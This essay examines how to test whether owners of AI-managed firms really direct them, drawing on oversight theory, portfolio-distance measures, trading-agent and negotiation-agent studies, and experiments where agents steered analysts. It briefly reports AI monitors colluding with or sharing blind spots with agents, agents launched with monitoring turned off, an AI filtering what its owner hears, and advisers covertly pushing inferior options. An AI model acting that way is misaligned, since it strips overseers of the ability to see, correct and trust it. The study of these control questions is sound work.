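McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argue that a legislature can control government agencies with little routine inspection. In what they call "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and its members step in when somebody complains.

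A patrol spends much of its time examining actions that harm nobody and still misses most violations, because it sees only a sample. The people an agency has harmed already know about the problem, and they do much of the work of reporting it. Their complaints also help Congress work out what a vague law should mean in particular cases. McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight may be a sensible preference for alarms.

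An alarm could save the tea shop's owner a lot of time. Suppose ten of her 2,000 weekly proposals break her rules. If she spends her three hours reading 60 proposals picked at random, she has only about a one in four chance of seeing any of the ten. If an alarm flagged all ten along with 40 harmless proposals, she could read all 50 in two and a half hours at the same pace.

But in McCubbins and Schwartz's account, the people who raise the alarm are separate from the agency. At an AI-managed firm, the AI may answer customers' complaints, watch the accounts and, as seems to happen at Andon Market, decide much of what the owner hears.

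An alarm gives the owner control only if it responds to what she objects to and the AI can't silence it. Separate AI monitors may help, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring turned off, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. A safer arrangement would include alarms that bypass the AI, such as a text from the bank about every payment over $5,000, or a phone line for customers to reach the owner directly.

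Outsiders will complain only about things that bother them. If the owner dislikes discounts, no customer will complain to her about getting one. She needs another way to check on wishes that nobody else shares, such as an accountant who looks for discounts every month.

The owner also has to be able to review flags as fast as they arrive. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers continued to read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people could work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough. The owner also has to answer while the firm can still reverse the decision, or the AI has to stop until she does.

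If an alarm meant to tell an owner about violations never goes off, the firm may be following her wishes or the alarm may be broken. An assessor can find out by planting a violation that the alarm should detect and checking whether the owner hears about it. One such test a month might take her ten minutes to deal with, and would be better evidence of control than several hours of reading the AI's own summaries.

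### When low hours count as evidence

Suppose two owners each spend ten minutes a week on their firms. The first wrote clear rules and has an accountant check that the firm follows them. She once called to reject a supplier, and the firm dropped it the same day. The second has never changed the AI's default settings and hears about the firm only from its weekly summary, although it has entered two new markets since he bought it. Low hours are weak evidence that the first owner doesn't direct her firm, because she has other ways to direct it that seem to work. They are much stronger evidence that the second doesn't direct his, because he would probably not find out if it did something he disliked.

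An assessor can refine the measure by asking which decisions the owner claims to make herself. If she says she personally judges all 40 of the firm's leases and major contracts each year, and each takes at least half an hour to understand, she needs at least 20 hours. If the records show two hours, and no meetings, calls or documents account for the rest, she can't have judged more than four of them properly.

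## How far do delegated portfolios differ from those owners would choose?

An owner who has only two hours a year for her firm's contracts may still get roughly the contracts she would have signed. To find out, an assessor has to compare what the manager did with what the owner would have done. This is easiest with investments, because a portfolio is a list of percentages. The evidence so far comes from investment clients, pension savers, volunteers in experiments and users of trading agents, not from owners of AI-managed firms.

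### Measuring the gap

The distance between a delegated portfolio and the owner-directed one, which the owner would choose without help, is

D = ½ × Σ |dᵢ − oᵢ|,

where dᵢ is the percentage of the delegated portfolio in asset i, and oᵢ is the percentage of the owner-directed portfolio in the same asset. Here is an invented example:

| | Delegated | Owner-directed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 60% | 35% | 25 |
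| Bonds | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Cash | 10% | 40% | 30 |

The differences add up to 60 percentage points, so the distance is 30%. If the owner had $100,000, she would have to move $30,000 to turn one portfolio into the other. The formula halves the sum because it counts each moved dollar twice, once in the asset it leaves and once in the asset it enters. If neither portfolio includes borrowing or bets on falling prices, the distance ranges from 0% for identical portfolios to 100% for portfolios with no shared assets.

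*How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (Cremers and Petajisto, 2009) introduced "active share", the share of a fund's holdings that differs from a stock index. To apply this measure to owners, an assessor would replace the index with the portfolio the owner would choose.

The result depends on how the assessor groups the assets. If each fund is its own category, two index funds that hold the same companies count as completely different assets, although few owners would mind which one they had. Grouping everything into stocks, bonds and cash solves that problem but hides a tobacco company that the owner would never knowingly buy. The assessor should also compare both portfolios on the same day. If an owner splits her money equally between stocks and bonds and the stocks double in price, her portfolio differs from her original choice by 17% without anyone changing their mind.

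### What would the owner have chosen?

One possible benchmark is an account that people manage themselves, since it records decisions made with real money. But people who invest alone differ from people who use advisers. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) uses survey data in which Canadian households with an adviser held 33% of their financial assets in stocks, compared with 20% for households without one. The advised households also had about twice as much money, higher incomes and more education, so they might have held more stocks even without an adviser.

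To isolate the advisers' effect, the researchers used new rules that made it more expensive to be an adviser everywhere in Canada except Quebec. The rules made households about 10% less likely to use an adviser. From that change, the researchers estimated that having an adviser raised the risky share of the affected households' portfolios by 30 percentage points. This was a larger effect than they had found by comparing similar households with and without advisers.

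Comparing two accounts owned by the same person avoids this problem but creates another. Someone may leave her retirement savings with an adviser and keep a small account for speculative bets, in which case the two portfolios would differ greatly because she wants them to.

An assessor could instead ask the owner to choose a portfolio before she sees any advice, so she can't copy it. But congruence depends on what an informed owner would choose, and she may know very little. If she picks 100% cash because she has never heard of index funds, she might gladly change her mind after a short explanation. The assessor could give her the explanation first, but whoever wrote it would then influence her choice.

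Stated goals are the easiest benchmark to collect because advisers already ask about them. But a goal like "moderate risk" has to be translated into a portfolio, and it might mean 40% in stocks or 60%. Investors also don't always understand their own preferences, according to *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study of people who used language models as advisers.

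People's answers about risk also change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer. The researchers then asked seven language models for advice on 800 of these households, changing only the risk answer. The recommended percentage in stocks moved by 10 to 16 points on average. Asking a model the same question twice moved it by about four points at most.

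Some people had probably changed their minds, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. But the advice changed by a similar amount when the researchers used answers that other people gave six months apart, with no crisis in between.

In a portfolio of stocks and one other asset, a change of 15 percentage points in the share held in stocks is a distance of 15%. A delegated portfolio could therefore be 15% away from an owner's stated goals only because she stated them on a different day. It is sensible to ask her to choose twice, a month apart. If her two portfolios differ by 12% and the AI's differs from each by 14%, the AI's portfolio is almost as close to her choices as they are to each other.

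### When a large gap is welcome and a small one means little

People often hire an adviser to get a portfolio they couldn't have built themselves. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied investors who adopted a robo-adviser, a program that builds a portfolio from a client's existing holdings and preferences. Investors who had been poorly diversified then held more stocks, with less volatility and better returns. Their new portfolios differed a lot from the ones they had chosen themselves, and most of them were probably glad of the change.

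In an earlier version, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), the researchers tested whether the program caused the improvement. The investors were clients of an Indian brokerage, whose staff phoned them to promote the program. The researchers compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up that day, and the results held.

Better returns don't show that the clients directed their portfolios, though. They had to authorise every trade, but they authorised the whole batch with one click, so their approvals are weak evidence that they considered each one. And some clients may have held only three stocks because they believed in those companies.

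A large distance from the index also doesn't show that a manager is skilled. Cremers and Petajisto found that, between 1980 and 2003, the US stock funds furthest from their indexes went on to beat them. But Cremers explains on the University of Notre Dame's *Active Share* page that the measure doesn't capture skill, since a fund that differs more from its index could also do worse.

A small distance is also hard to interpret. Suppose an AI recommends 60% stocks, 30% bonds and 10% cash, and the owner then writes down 58%, 30% and 12% as her own choice. The distance is only 2%. She may agree with the AI, or she may have started from its numbers because she had none of her own.

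Savers in Sweden's public pension system can choose among hundreds of funds, and those who don't choose go into a default fund. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018), in *When Nudges Are Forever*, analysed the decisions of all 7.3 million savers from 2000 to 2016. They concluded that the system's initial influence on people's choices had lasted almost two decades. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, 67% of savers chose their own funds in 2000, when advertisements from the government and fund companies encouraged them to. The figure was 18% among people who joined in 2001 and 1% among those who joined in 2016. Later savers were different people, but preferences about investments are unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

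In 2010, a rule change allowed the default fund to borrow money to buy more stocks, which made it much riskier. Very few savers left, although they could have moved to a fund almost identical to the old default. Some may have trusted the fund's managers to judge the risk, but many probably never heard about the change. An assessor who treated staying as a choice would have found no difference, before or after the change, between the portfolios the remaining savers held and the ones they would choose.

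People who had chosen a fund did not necessarily keep watching it. In 2017, journalists reported self-serving deals at Allra, one of the fund companies, and Allra's auditor reported the company to the authorities. A month later, only 32% of the savers who had held Allra's funds at the start of the year had left.

### Do portfolios vary with their owners' wishes?

A better test than distance is whether owners who want different things get different portfolios. Suppose three clients want 20%, 50% and 80% of their money in stocks. One adviser puts all three at 50%. Another puts them at 40%, 70% and 100%, which is 20 points more than each client wants. The average distance between what clients want and what they get is 20 points for both advisers, but only the second adviser's portfolios depend on what the clients want.

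The difference is clearer in a formula:

percentage in stocks = a + b × (percentage the client wants),

where a is the adviser's own contribution and b is how closely the portfolio follows the client. For the first adviser, a is 50 and b is 0. For the second, a is 20 and b is 1. The second adviser's clients can get 50% by asking for 30%, whereas the first adviser's clients get 50% whatever they ask for.

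The published version of the Canadian study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), applies this idea to more than 10,000 human advisers and their 800,000 clients. Clients' wishes had some effect. Those least willing to take risks had 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and those most willing had 80%. But clients' characteristics, including their risk tolerance, age, income and financial knowledge, together explained only 12% of the variation in this percentage. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and the two together explained 30%. (The first two figures add up to more than 30% because they overlap, for instance when an adviser's clients resemble each other.)

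Advisers mattered even more for the share of a client's stock investment that stayed in Canada. Clients' characteristics explained 4% of the variation in this share, and adding the adviser's identity explained another 24%.

Cautious people might seek out cautious advisers, so differences between advisers' clients could partly reflect preferences that the researchers couldn't measure. To check, they followed clients who changed advisers only because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from those of the old adviser's clients and towards those of the new adviser's clients. In their 2014 version, Foerster and colleagues also found that the best predictor of a client's risk-taking was how the adviser invested his or her own money.

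The 12% probably understates clients' influence, because a questionnaire measures wishes only roughly. In the US survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, the correlation between the same people's two answers was only 0.47. Even an adviser who followed every client's real attitude to risk would therefore seem fairly unresponsive to a single answer. The Canadian researchers partly dealt with this by studying clients who had switched advisers, which let them account for any lasting difference between those clients, whether or not a questionnaire had captured it. Such differences explained 30% of the variation in the 2014 version, and adding the advisers raised the figure to 45%, so the advisers still mattered a good deal.

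These percentages also depend on how much clients' wishes differ. If every client wanted 60% in stocks, their wishes would explain none of the variation, even if advisers followed them exactly. An assessor should therefore estimate b as well as the share of variation explained, and choose owners whose wishes differ.

### Language models as advisers

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a list of 20 investment products. They measured the similarity J between two portfolios, which converts to distance as

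D = (1 − J) ÷ (1 + J).

The reported averages imply that two clients of the same model had portfolios roughly 45% to 59% apart. Making the models search the web first made clients' portfolios more similar for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, the distance fell from about 47% to 40%.

Ross and Lo describe the portfolios as homogeneous, but distances of that size still leave a lot of variety. A bigger problem seems to be that, for most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the portfolio, while income carried very little.

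Language models can look very responsive by the measure b. The seven newer models that Bakshi and colleagues tested changed the recommended share in stocks by about 20 to 29 percentage points for each step on the four-step risk question. Among US households, a one-step difference in the answer goes with a difference of about 10 points in the share they hold in stocks. But if a client's answer is partly noise, a model can follow it closely and still recommend a portfolio the client doesn't want.

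For clients who had said they would take no financial risk at all, warning the models that this answer was unreliable raised the average recommended stock allocation from 4% to 22%. Some of these clients presumably meant their answer, so the warning made the recommendations worse for them.

A follow-up question worked much better. When clients said they had picked the wrong answer, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models fully followed the change when clients confirmed it was deliberate. The researchers wrote the clients' replies, which were clearer than most real ones would be.

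People may also receive different portfolios for reasons other than what they ask for. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 recommended different percentages in stocks to men and women. Two thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the remaining third came from gender labels attached to otherwise identical prompts. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that some variation is justified because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. Even if the variation is good advice, the third that comes from gender labels is not evidence that clients direct their portfolios.

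The choice of model can matter much as the choice of human adviser does. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), describing different clients changed every model's risk profile, but to different degrees. An assessor therefore can't assume that one model adapts to its clients because another does. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* similarly recommends testing each model client by client instead of relying on its average recommendations.

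### Written instructions or past choices?

An owner can tell an AI agent what she wants or let it learn from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with 267 US adults who were choosing between lotteries, not running firms. Each participant made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one agent the instructions and another the 13 choices, then checked how often each agent matched the participant's own choices in 13 new pairs of lotteries.

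The agent with the past choices matched participants 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the participant. These rates are rough estimates of congruence, and most of the agreement did not depend on participants' individual wishes. The instructions added only six percentage points, but an assessor who saw 71% agreement might credit them with all of it.

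An agent can match people's choices especially easily when almost everyone wants the same thing. The agent with the instructions matched participants 95% of the time on questions where one lottery was plainly better, but only 66% of the time on harder ones. A firm's decision log probably contains many easy decisions, such as renewing the insurance, so an assessor would learn more from decisions on which owners tend to disagree.

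The participants' written instructions seem to have been the weak point. They averaged 239 characters, and as few as two past choices could be just as informative. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, the match rate was 73%. *Agentic Interactions* also found that people vary in their ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue their aims. Even with an obedient AI, some owners may therefore have little influence on a subject because they can't put their wishes into words.

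When participants judged which agent served them better, 56% chose correctly, excluding ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An owner's confidence in her AI manager is therefore weak evidence that it does what she would do.

If an owner changes her mind, an agent that relies on her past choices may keep following them until she has made enough new ones, whereas she can rewrite an instruction in a minute. This experiment wasn't designed to measure that delay. When the models were given both instructions and past choices and the two conflicted, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%.

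### Agents that trade for their owners

Trading agents are more like AI-managed firms, because they act for weeks without asking about each decision. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two groups of them. In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 agents for 21 days. In the second, users created between 500 and 600 agents, most of which traded pretend money at live prices. In both, users could adjust five sliders, including one for risk and one for trading frequency, and write a strategy in their own words.

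In the second group, users strongly influenced how much risk their agents took. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage, the size of a bet relative to the money behind it, by about 0.4. When users specified a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely.

Owners seem to have had less influence on what the agents bought and sold. The software showed each agent a list of nine assets out of about 100, and 47% of new positions were in those nine, about five times the share expected by chance. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset that only just made the list of top gainers as one that only just missed it. The company that built the software affected portfolios across the whole group by deciding where the list ended.

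*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of agents that trade stocks, found that rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought. An owner could therefore direct how much of her money is at risk but have only nominal control over which stocks it is invested in. A single measure of the distance between the agent's portfolio and the one she would choose combines these two differences, so an assessor should compare the total invested in stocks first, and then the particular stocks.

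In the first group, the agents' portfolios became more alike over the three weeks. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. It seems unlikely that so many users independently wanted that token. But part of the three-week trend may come from the tournament's rules, which periodically eliminated the weakest of its 12 tokens, leaving fewer to choose from.

The two systems also handled contradictory wishes differently. If a user set trading frequency to low but wrote an aggressive strategy, the sliders limited the agent in the first system, while the agent in the second often followed the written strategy. One agent in the second system opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had already been deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Its portfolio may have been very close to what its user once wanted, so the assessor has to compare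 a delegated portfolio with the owner's current wishes.

### From portfolios to firms

An operating firm's budget is the nearest thing it has to a portfolio. Before seeing the AI's plan, the tea shop's owner could divide next quarter's spending among tea, advertising, wages and packaging. The assessor could then use the same formula to calculate the distance between her budget and the AI's.

An investor can buy almost any mix of stocks and bonds, but a shop can't halve its rent just because its owner wants to spend less. The assessor should therefore ask the owner for a budget the firm could carry out, and exclude commitments the firm can't get out of yet. If the AI signed a five-year lease before she bought the shop, the rent isn't evidence of whether the AI follows her wishes now.

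A budget also leaves out many of the decisions that owners care about. Renting the customer list to an advertiser costs the shop nothing, so the distance between the two budgets could be zero even if the owner would be furious. For choices like this, the assessor could ask the owner to decide a sample of real cases before she learns what the AI did, then measure how often her decisions match the AI's. That rate needs a baseline like Ellis and Huang's 65%. The assessor could get one by giving the same cases to a copy of the AI that has no information about the owner and measuring how often its decisions match hers.

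Comparing owners would carry over best if one AI product ran many similar firms. If it managed 200 tea shops, an assessor could check whether the shops whose owners dislike discounts offer fewer of them, and how much of the remaining variation depends on each shop's version of the AI. A software update would serve the same purpose as an adviser's retirement in Canada. If most of the shops began discounting in the week of an update, though no owner had asked for it and nothing else had changed, the new version would be the likely cause. The assessor would still have to allow for differences in location and customers, which affect shops much more than portfolios.

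This comparison requires owners who want different things. If a shop has only one owner and there are no similar shops, the assessor would have to compare what the shop does before and after that owner's wishes change.

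## Does the firm change course when the owner's wishes change?

In a preference-shift test, researchers change what the owner asks for and check whether the firm's conduct changes with it. This is the most direct use of the counterfactual criterion. Researchers don't seem to have run such a test on an AI-managed firm. The closest experiments studied AI company employees whose agents traded for them, and analysts who worked with a coding agent.

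### Randomising an instruction

The firm will carry out the instruction, so the owner has to be willing to accept either version. Suppose a tea shop's owner doesn't mind whether the AI is generous or sparing with free samples. Each week for 40 weeks, the assessor flips a coin to decide which the owner requests. The owner sends the request the way she normally would, because a specially formatted command might get more attention.

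The assessor keeps the AI model, its permissions and its budget the same throughout, and counts the samples from packing records instead of asking the AI. If more orders include samples in the "generous" weeks, the instruction is the likely cause, because those weeks were chosen by coin toss, regardless of the season or the customers.

One week may be too short a time between changes. One of the trading agents discussed earlier was still following a strategy three weeks after it was deleted, and a tea shop that slow to respond would seem to ignore its owner if she changed her request every Monday. Longer periods avoid this problem and let the assessor record how long the shop takes to respond to each change.

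The second half of the test holds the instruction fixed and changes the model. If the shop's conduct depends mostly on which model runs it, choosing or updating the model affects samples more than the owner's requests do. The owner may make those changes herself, but a software company she has never spoken to may make them instead.

### A worked example

The assessor can run both halves together by giving each combination of instruction and model ten of the 40 weeks, in random order. A simple regression then separates the two effects:

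y = a + b × I + m × M + error,

where y is the percentage of orders that include a sample, I is 1 in the "generous" weeks and 0 in the "sparing" weeks, and M is 1 when model B runs the shop and 0 when model A does. The coefficient b is the effect of the instruction, m is the effect of the model, and a is the percentage under model A with the "sparing" instruction. The error covers everything else that varies from week to week.

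Here are invented averages for two shops:

| Orders with a free sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First shop, "sparing" | 6% | 10% |
| First shop, "generous" | 26% | 30% |
| Second shop, "sparing" | 10% | 28% |
| Second shop, "generous" | 12% | 30% |

In the first shop, b is 20 percentage points and m is 4, so the owner's request has five times as much effect as the model. In the second, b is 2 and m is 18. An assessor who saw only the bottom right-hand figure for each shop could not tell them apart, because in both the owner asked for generosity and 30% of orders included samples.

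If the weekly percentages typically vary by about eight points for other reasons, each coefficient has a margin of error of about five points. The first owner's influence is then between 15 and 25 points. The second owner's could be from slightly below zero to about 7 points, so the test rules out a large effect of her request but not a small one.

AI agents' results can vary considerably even when their set-up stays the same. Akata (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested coding agents on four scientific tasks and found that about 54% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. An evaluator who compares the firm's behaviour only once before and once after the owner's wishes change could therefore easily mistake this variation for obedience or defiance.

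The regression also assumes that an instruction has the same effect under both models. If the instruction moved samples by 20 points under model A and by 4 under model B, b would be 12, which is wrong for both. The assessor can add a term, k × I × M, where k is the difference between the instruction's effects under the two models. This difference matters to an owner whose supplier is about to replace the model, because the new one might respond less to her instructions.

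The owner's influence may also depend on how she expresses her wishes. Akata found that asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on whether it did so, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. An owner who asks for fewer samples and sees no change might succeed by capping the sample budget in the software, so an assessor should test both methods before concluding that she is an owner in name only.

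### Testing the owner's part

A test that assigns the owner's instructions can make an inattentive owner look as if he directs the firm. Suppose someone hasn't thought about his shop in a year. If an assessor tells him what to ask for and the AI complies, b will be high. But he would still be a nominal owner, because without the assessor he would never have formed a view or noticed what the shop was doing.

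The assessor could test the whole process, from the owner's wish to the firm's action, by giving owners a reason to want something new and then leaving them alone. With 100 owners of similar shops, the assessor might offer a randomly chosen half $500 each if their shop uses less plastic packaging by the end of the quarter, and tell the AI nothing. Those owners then have to find out how much plastic the shop uses, ask for less and make sure the AI complies. If plastic use falls only in the shops whose owners were offered the money, the owners' new wish changed what the firms did. If it doesn't fall in those shops, some of the owners may have decided that $500 wasn't worth the trouble.

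Another design uses wishes the owner already has and randomises only the timing of her requests. Suppose she wants 12 changes, such as thicker boxes and a new supplier of green tea. She raises six, chosen at random, this month and the other six next month. If this month the shop makes five of the first six changes and one of the other six, mentioning a change raised its chance of happening this month from 17% to 83%.

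This design underrates a manager that anticipates its owner's wishes well. If the AI made all 12 changes before the owner raised any of them, mentioning them would seem to have no effect. An arbitrary request, like the one about samples, avoids this problem because a coin flip decides it and the AI can't predict the result.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a preference-shift test on people whom AI agents represent. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate, and the answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. In the version of the market where employees exchanged the goods, the agents struck 186 deals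 worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead. Anthropic did not randomise the instructions. To study their effect, it had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

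The ranges in this table are approximate 95% confidence intervals worked out from Anthropic's estimates and p-values:

| | Effect of the stronger model | Effect of asking for aggressive bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (0 to 14) | +5.2 points (−8 to 18) |
| Price a seller receives | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | about +$1 (−$0.80 to $2.70) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to $4.50) |

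People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each. The price differences are fairly large for items with a median price of $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. For prices, the evidence suggests that model quality had a larger effect, but the estimates for instructions are too uncertain to rule out an effect of similar size. For the chance of selling an item, the two estimated effects are nearly the same, and neither is statistically significant.

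*Project Swap* (2026), a later Anthropic experiment, supports the company's conclusion better. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected how well the agents negotiated more than the instructions did.

But these results partly reflect the agents' skill. Almost every seller wants a higher price, so an agent that gets one would serve almost any owner better. An owner's influence should be easier to see where owners want different things, and in those cases Project Deal's agents often did as their owners asked. One employee told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout the market. Another let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls.

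Items from people who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for roughly $6 more, but almost all of that gap came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Naming a high price may therefore have influenced the agent even though asking it to be tough didn't. It's hard to be sure, because people with better things to sell presumably ask for more.

How well an agent follows its owner's wishes also depends on what it knows about the owner. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books after chatting with Claude for about five minutes, and their agents put the same book ahead in 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about the participants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In Akata's experiments, the information given to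 an agent had a larger effect than the size of its model. An owner whose firm ignores her may therefore have an obedient AI that knows too little about what she wants.

Participants could hardly tell which model had served them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily happen by chance. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. The owner of an AI-managed firm might likewise not notice that a change of model had cost her money, so an assessor can't rely on her complaints to detect the loss.

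### When the agent has a preference of its own

In Project Deal, people gave instructions and the agents acted. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reversed this by giving the agents preferences and observing what people did. The participants were 50 professional analysts, not owners. Each worked with Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

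In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. The others concerned the method of comparison, which farms to include, how to weight them and the final recommendation. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts didn't know that it had an assigned preference.

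Analysts whose agents favoured one option served as the comparison group for the other. On the four decisions about method, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time; 50% would have meant that the agent made no difference. In the regression, an agent's preference for an option raised the chance that the analyst would choose it by 72 percentage points.

Its direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four assigned preferences about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An owner could therefore make the final decision herself after the AI has largely settled it by choosing what to count and compare.

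Some of these analysts may have followed the agent because they had no view of their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

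The agent also helped them. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The report also gives a median time of 65 minutes with AI, down from 90 without it. Someone who wants a sound analysis and doesn't mind which defensible method it uses has good reason to go along with such an agent.

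The study used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. An owner who has run a tea shop for ten years might be harder to sway about tea. Even so, the analysts' research experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

### Natural experiments

When an owner sells a firm, dies or falls ill, an assessor can check whether the firm's conduct depends on its owner without having to arrange a test. The check works only if nothing else that affects the firm's conduct changes at the same time. Researchers have used comparable events to study legislators, large shareholders and chief executives. Only the large shareholders are owners, so the studies of the other two groups are useful here mainly for their method.

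In their 1983 article, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran studied how the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, responded when its overseers in Congress changed. Around 1980, Congress attacked the agency for being too aggressive. Most of the senators on the responsible subcommittee had recently been replaced by members who wanted less regulation. Weingast and Moran argued that the agency had been doing what the earlier members wanted, not acting outside Congress's control. They also found that its mix of cases in the 1960s and 1970s had shifted with the subcommittee's political leanings.

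This is a preference-shift test without randomization. Its weakness is that voters who wanted more consumer protection might have both elected different senators and influenced the agency directly. The agency's actions would then have tracked the senators' preferences even if the senators had no control over it.

An assessor could apply the method when someone buys or inherits an AI-managed firm and keeps the same AI. If the old owner wanted growth and the new one wants steady income, and the firm then stops opening branches, the owner's wishes probably affected its decisions. Skyfall's purchases can't be used for this because the three businesses each got a new owner and an AI manager at about the same time.

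Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Policies*, compared different owners instead of waiting for one to change. They followed large shareholders across the US public companies in which each held a stake, and found that companies with the same large shareholder behaved alike to a significant extent. Some shareholders' companies invested more, borrowed more or paid their chief executives more than other shareholders' companies did, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies.

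A shareholder might simply buy into companies that already follow the policies it prefers. The results were consistent with this explanation for mutual funds, but with real influence for activists, pension funds, private equity firms and individuals. For AI-managed firms, an assessor would check whether a firm moved towards its new owner's usual policies after the purchase or was already following them. If all of an owner's firms use the same AI, the assessor would also have to compare them with other owners' firms that use it, to avoid attributing the AI's tendencies to the owner.

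In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) compared Danish firms' results when their chief executives were in hospital with the same firms' results at other times, and found that the hospital stays affected profitability and investment. Stays by other senior executives had no similar effect, which suggests that the cause was the chief executive's absence in particular, not just the disruption of having someone away.

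An owner's illness is harder to interpret than a chief executive's, because a firm that carries on unchanged may be following the owner's instructions or ignoring her. If she changes an instruction in her first week back and the firm follows it, the firm was probably acting on her instructions while she was ill.

### Wishes that came from the AI

A firm can follow its owner's wishes perfectly even when its AI supplied those wishes. Suppose an AI that runs 100 tea shops recommends one of two suppliers to each owner, chosen by coin flip. If owners accept the recommendation as often as the analysts did, 86 will ask for the recommended supplier, and all 100 shops will do as their owners ask. The preference-shift test would show complete obedience, although a coin flip had determined most of the choices.

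It's debatable whether these owners direct their firms. If an accountant convinced the owner that a supplier was about to go bankrupt, we would still say that changing suppliers was her decision. In the coin-flip case, though, the AI would have argued just as well for the other supplier, so its arguments don't explain why the firm chose this one.

Bad advice can also sway people, even when they call it helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 participants rate four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly meant to promote one of three inferior options. In financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, these advisers moved people towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 79% to 87% of participants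 called them helpful, compared with about 98% for a neutral adviser.

An AI can also shape owners' wishes without anyone giving it a hidden aim. In one check in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an agent with no assigned preference still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of owners take advice from the same model, their wishes could become more alike, and all their firms might still pass a preference-shift test. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped build agents to represent their views on household energy. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their views to match.

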